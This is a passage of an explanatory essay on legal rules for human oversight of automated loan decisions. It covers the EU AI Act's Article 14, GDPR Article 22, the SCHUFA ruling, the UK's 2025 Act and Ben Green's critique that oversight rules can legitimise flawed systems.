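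| High-risk system | Example | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Systems used in listed areas such as credit, employment and education | The bank's loan system | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by certain EU safety laws | AI in a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

A system already in use or on sale before its deadline has to meet the requirement only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor could therefore keep selling an unchanged lending system after December 2027. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. For AI in regulated products, the Commission can also limit specific requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection.

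The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems had come out, on quality management. The rest were still in development, so companies have no official standard for testing whether oversight is "effective".

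The same regulation weakened a duty that already applies. Providers and deployers once had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to support its development, and the European Union states that they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Legislators chose not to require a minimum level of knowledge, even about AI. This does not directly contradict the threshold, because AI literacy is not the same as understanding a task.

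### Data protection law and the token human

European data protection law already applies to the bank, and it addresses the loan officer's role through the applicant's rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

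European data protection authorities said in guidelines finalised in 2018 that an employer can't avoid Article 22, which covers solely automated decisions, by having someone click "confirm". Human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A passive approver would not meet this standard, so the hotel worker's refusal would count as automated and the bank would need one of the exceptions to justify it.

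SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that predicted whether people would repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants could be left without an explanation, because the agency would say it had decided nothing and the lender would be unable to explain the score.

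The SCHUFA ruling therefore concerns how much weight the score carries, whereas the threshold concerns what the officer understands. For example, an officer who overturned every fifth score at random would make the score less decisive without understanding anything. A skilled officer might agree with nearly every score for good reasons, and a court that looked only at outcomes could conclude that the score had decided the cases.

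Under the UK's rewritten version of these rules, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the result. The Act doesn't say how much a person must understand, though it lets the government make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. Passive approval probably would not count, because it makes no difference to the decision.

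Failing the UK test has milder consequences. The Act generally permits significant automated decisions, but limits them more tightly when they rely on sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British bank with a passive approver could therefore admit that its refusals are automated and have its experienced staff handle complaints. That may protect the hotel worker better than a three-minute confirmation.

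| Rule | What it examines | Would a passive approver be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether the system's design enables people to oversee it | Possibly for the provider, but the deployer must still choose someone competent |
| GDPR, Article 22, as regulators interpret it | Whether a person with authority and competence considered the case | No |
| SCHUFA ruling | Whether the decision draws strongly on an automated score | No, if the approver nearly always follows the score |
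| UK Act of 2025 | Whether human involvement was meaningful | Probably not, but the Act does not define "meaningful" |

All of these rules are hard for outsiders to enforce. The hotel worker cannot tell whether the person named on the letter understood the file. The two months of Cigna denials became public only because journalists obtained company documents. If the bank wrongly presents its refusals as human decisions, applicants may never learn that they had a right to challenge them as automated decisions.

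### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that oversight rules can do harm even when organisations follow them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies ask for. He also argued that the policies make faulty or controversial systems look acceptable, because officials can point to a human who has the final say.

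Suppose a city wants to use a system that often misjudges which families need help. Without a human in the loop, critics would ask whether the city should use it at all. Once the city promises that a social worker will review every recommendation, they ask how the social worker should behave instead. If a family later comes to harm, the city can say that the social worker should have caught the error. On Green's account, oversight rules can help create the crumple zones that Elish described. Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, also objects that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

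Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm for a decision, it should have to justify that use and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to review and reject this justification. Article 14 asks providers to design for effective oversight but doesn't itself require them to show that overseers catch errors.

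A bank could run such a test before relying on its officers. Suppose they review 500 past applications for which experts have established the right decision, and the AI's recommendation is wrong in 40. The officers correct 12 of these but also overturn 23 of the 460 correct recommendations.

| Who decides | Wrong decisions out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Officers without AI | 60 |
| AI with officers' review | 51 (28 missed and 23 introduced) |
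| AI alone | 40 |

In this invented example, human review makes the AI's results worse, unless the 12 errors that officers correct matter much more than the 23 they introduce. A bank that compared only the first two rows would miss this and conclude that its AI with human review was an improvement. Demanding proof that oversight works is also not enough, because the oversight fails here, but banning the AI would bring back the least accurate method. Green's other requirement, that the agency justify the use of the algorithm itself, is therefore essential. The agency has to compare the alternatives and consider whether people should have to accept an automated decision of this kind at all.

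His proposal is harder to apply to a private company, which has no duty to put its choice of software to a public vote. A financial regulator could demand the evidence instead. The results would also go out of date when the bank changes its AI or its staff, so one successful trial before launch wouldn't be enough.

### What a person can still contribute

Even if officers add nothing to the AI's average accuracy, the bank may have good reasons to keep a person involved, including that applicants need someone to appeal to. The hotel worker can explain that the hotel closes every winter and rehires the same staff each spring. An officer can see that this fact matters and was missing without reconstructing the AI's assessment, but needs the authority to reopen the case and access to an underwriter who can reassess it.

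People may also want someone to listen to them and answer for the decision, whether or not it is correct. This is a reason to keep a person involved, but only if the bank is honest about what that person does. If the bank lets applicants believe that an officer assessed their file when the officer only confirmed the AI's answer, it gains trust it hasn't earned, which is Green's complaint.

Stopping a system often takes less understanding than checking its work. Suppose a bank's system normally refuses 10% of applicants and one Monday refuses 40%. An officer can halt it without knowing whether the cause is a software update or a corrupted file. This works best for sudden failures. If the AI had always treated seasonal workers unfairly, the officer would see nothing unusual on the screen. Stopping the system also delays applicants who need money urgently, so the bank should decide in advance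 who will handle their applications.

Someone who cannot assess loans might still be above the threshold for this narrower job. They would need to know the normal refusal rate, how to stop the system and whom to call. The bank should then describe the job accurately and not record the officer's presence as a review of each loan. The officer shares responsibility for the result if they ignore a refusal rate of 40%, but the bank is responsible if a single unfair refusal goes out on a normal day.
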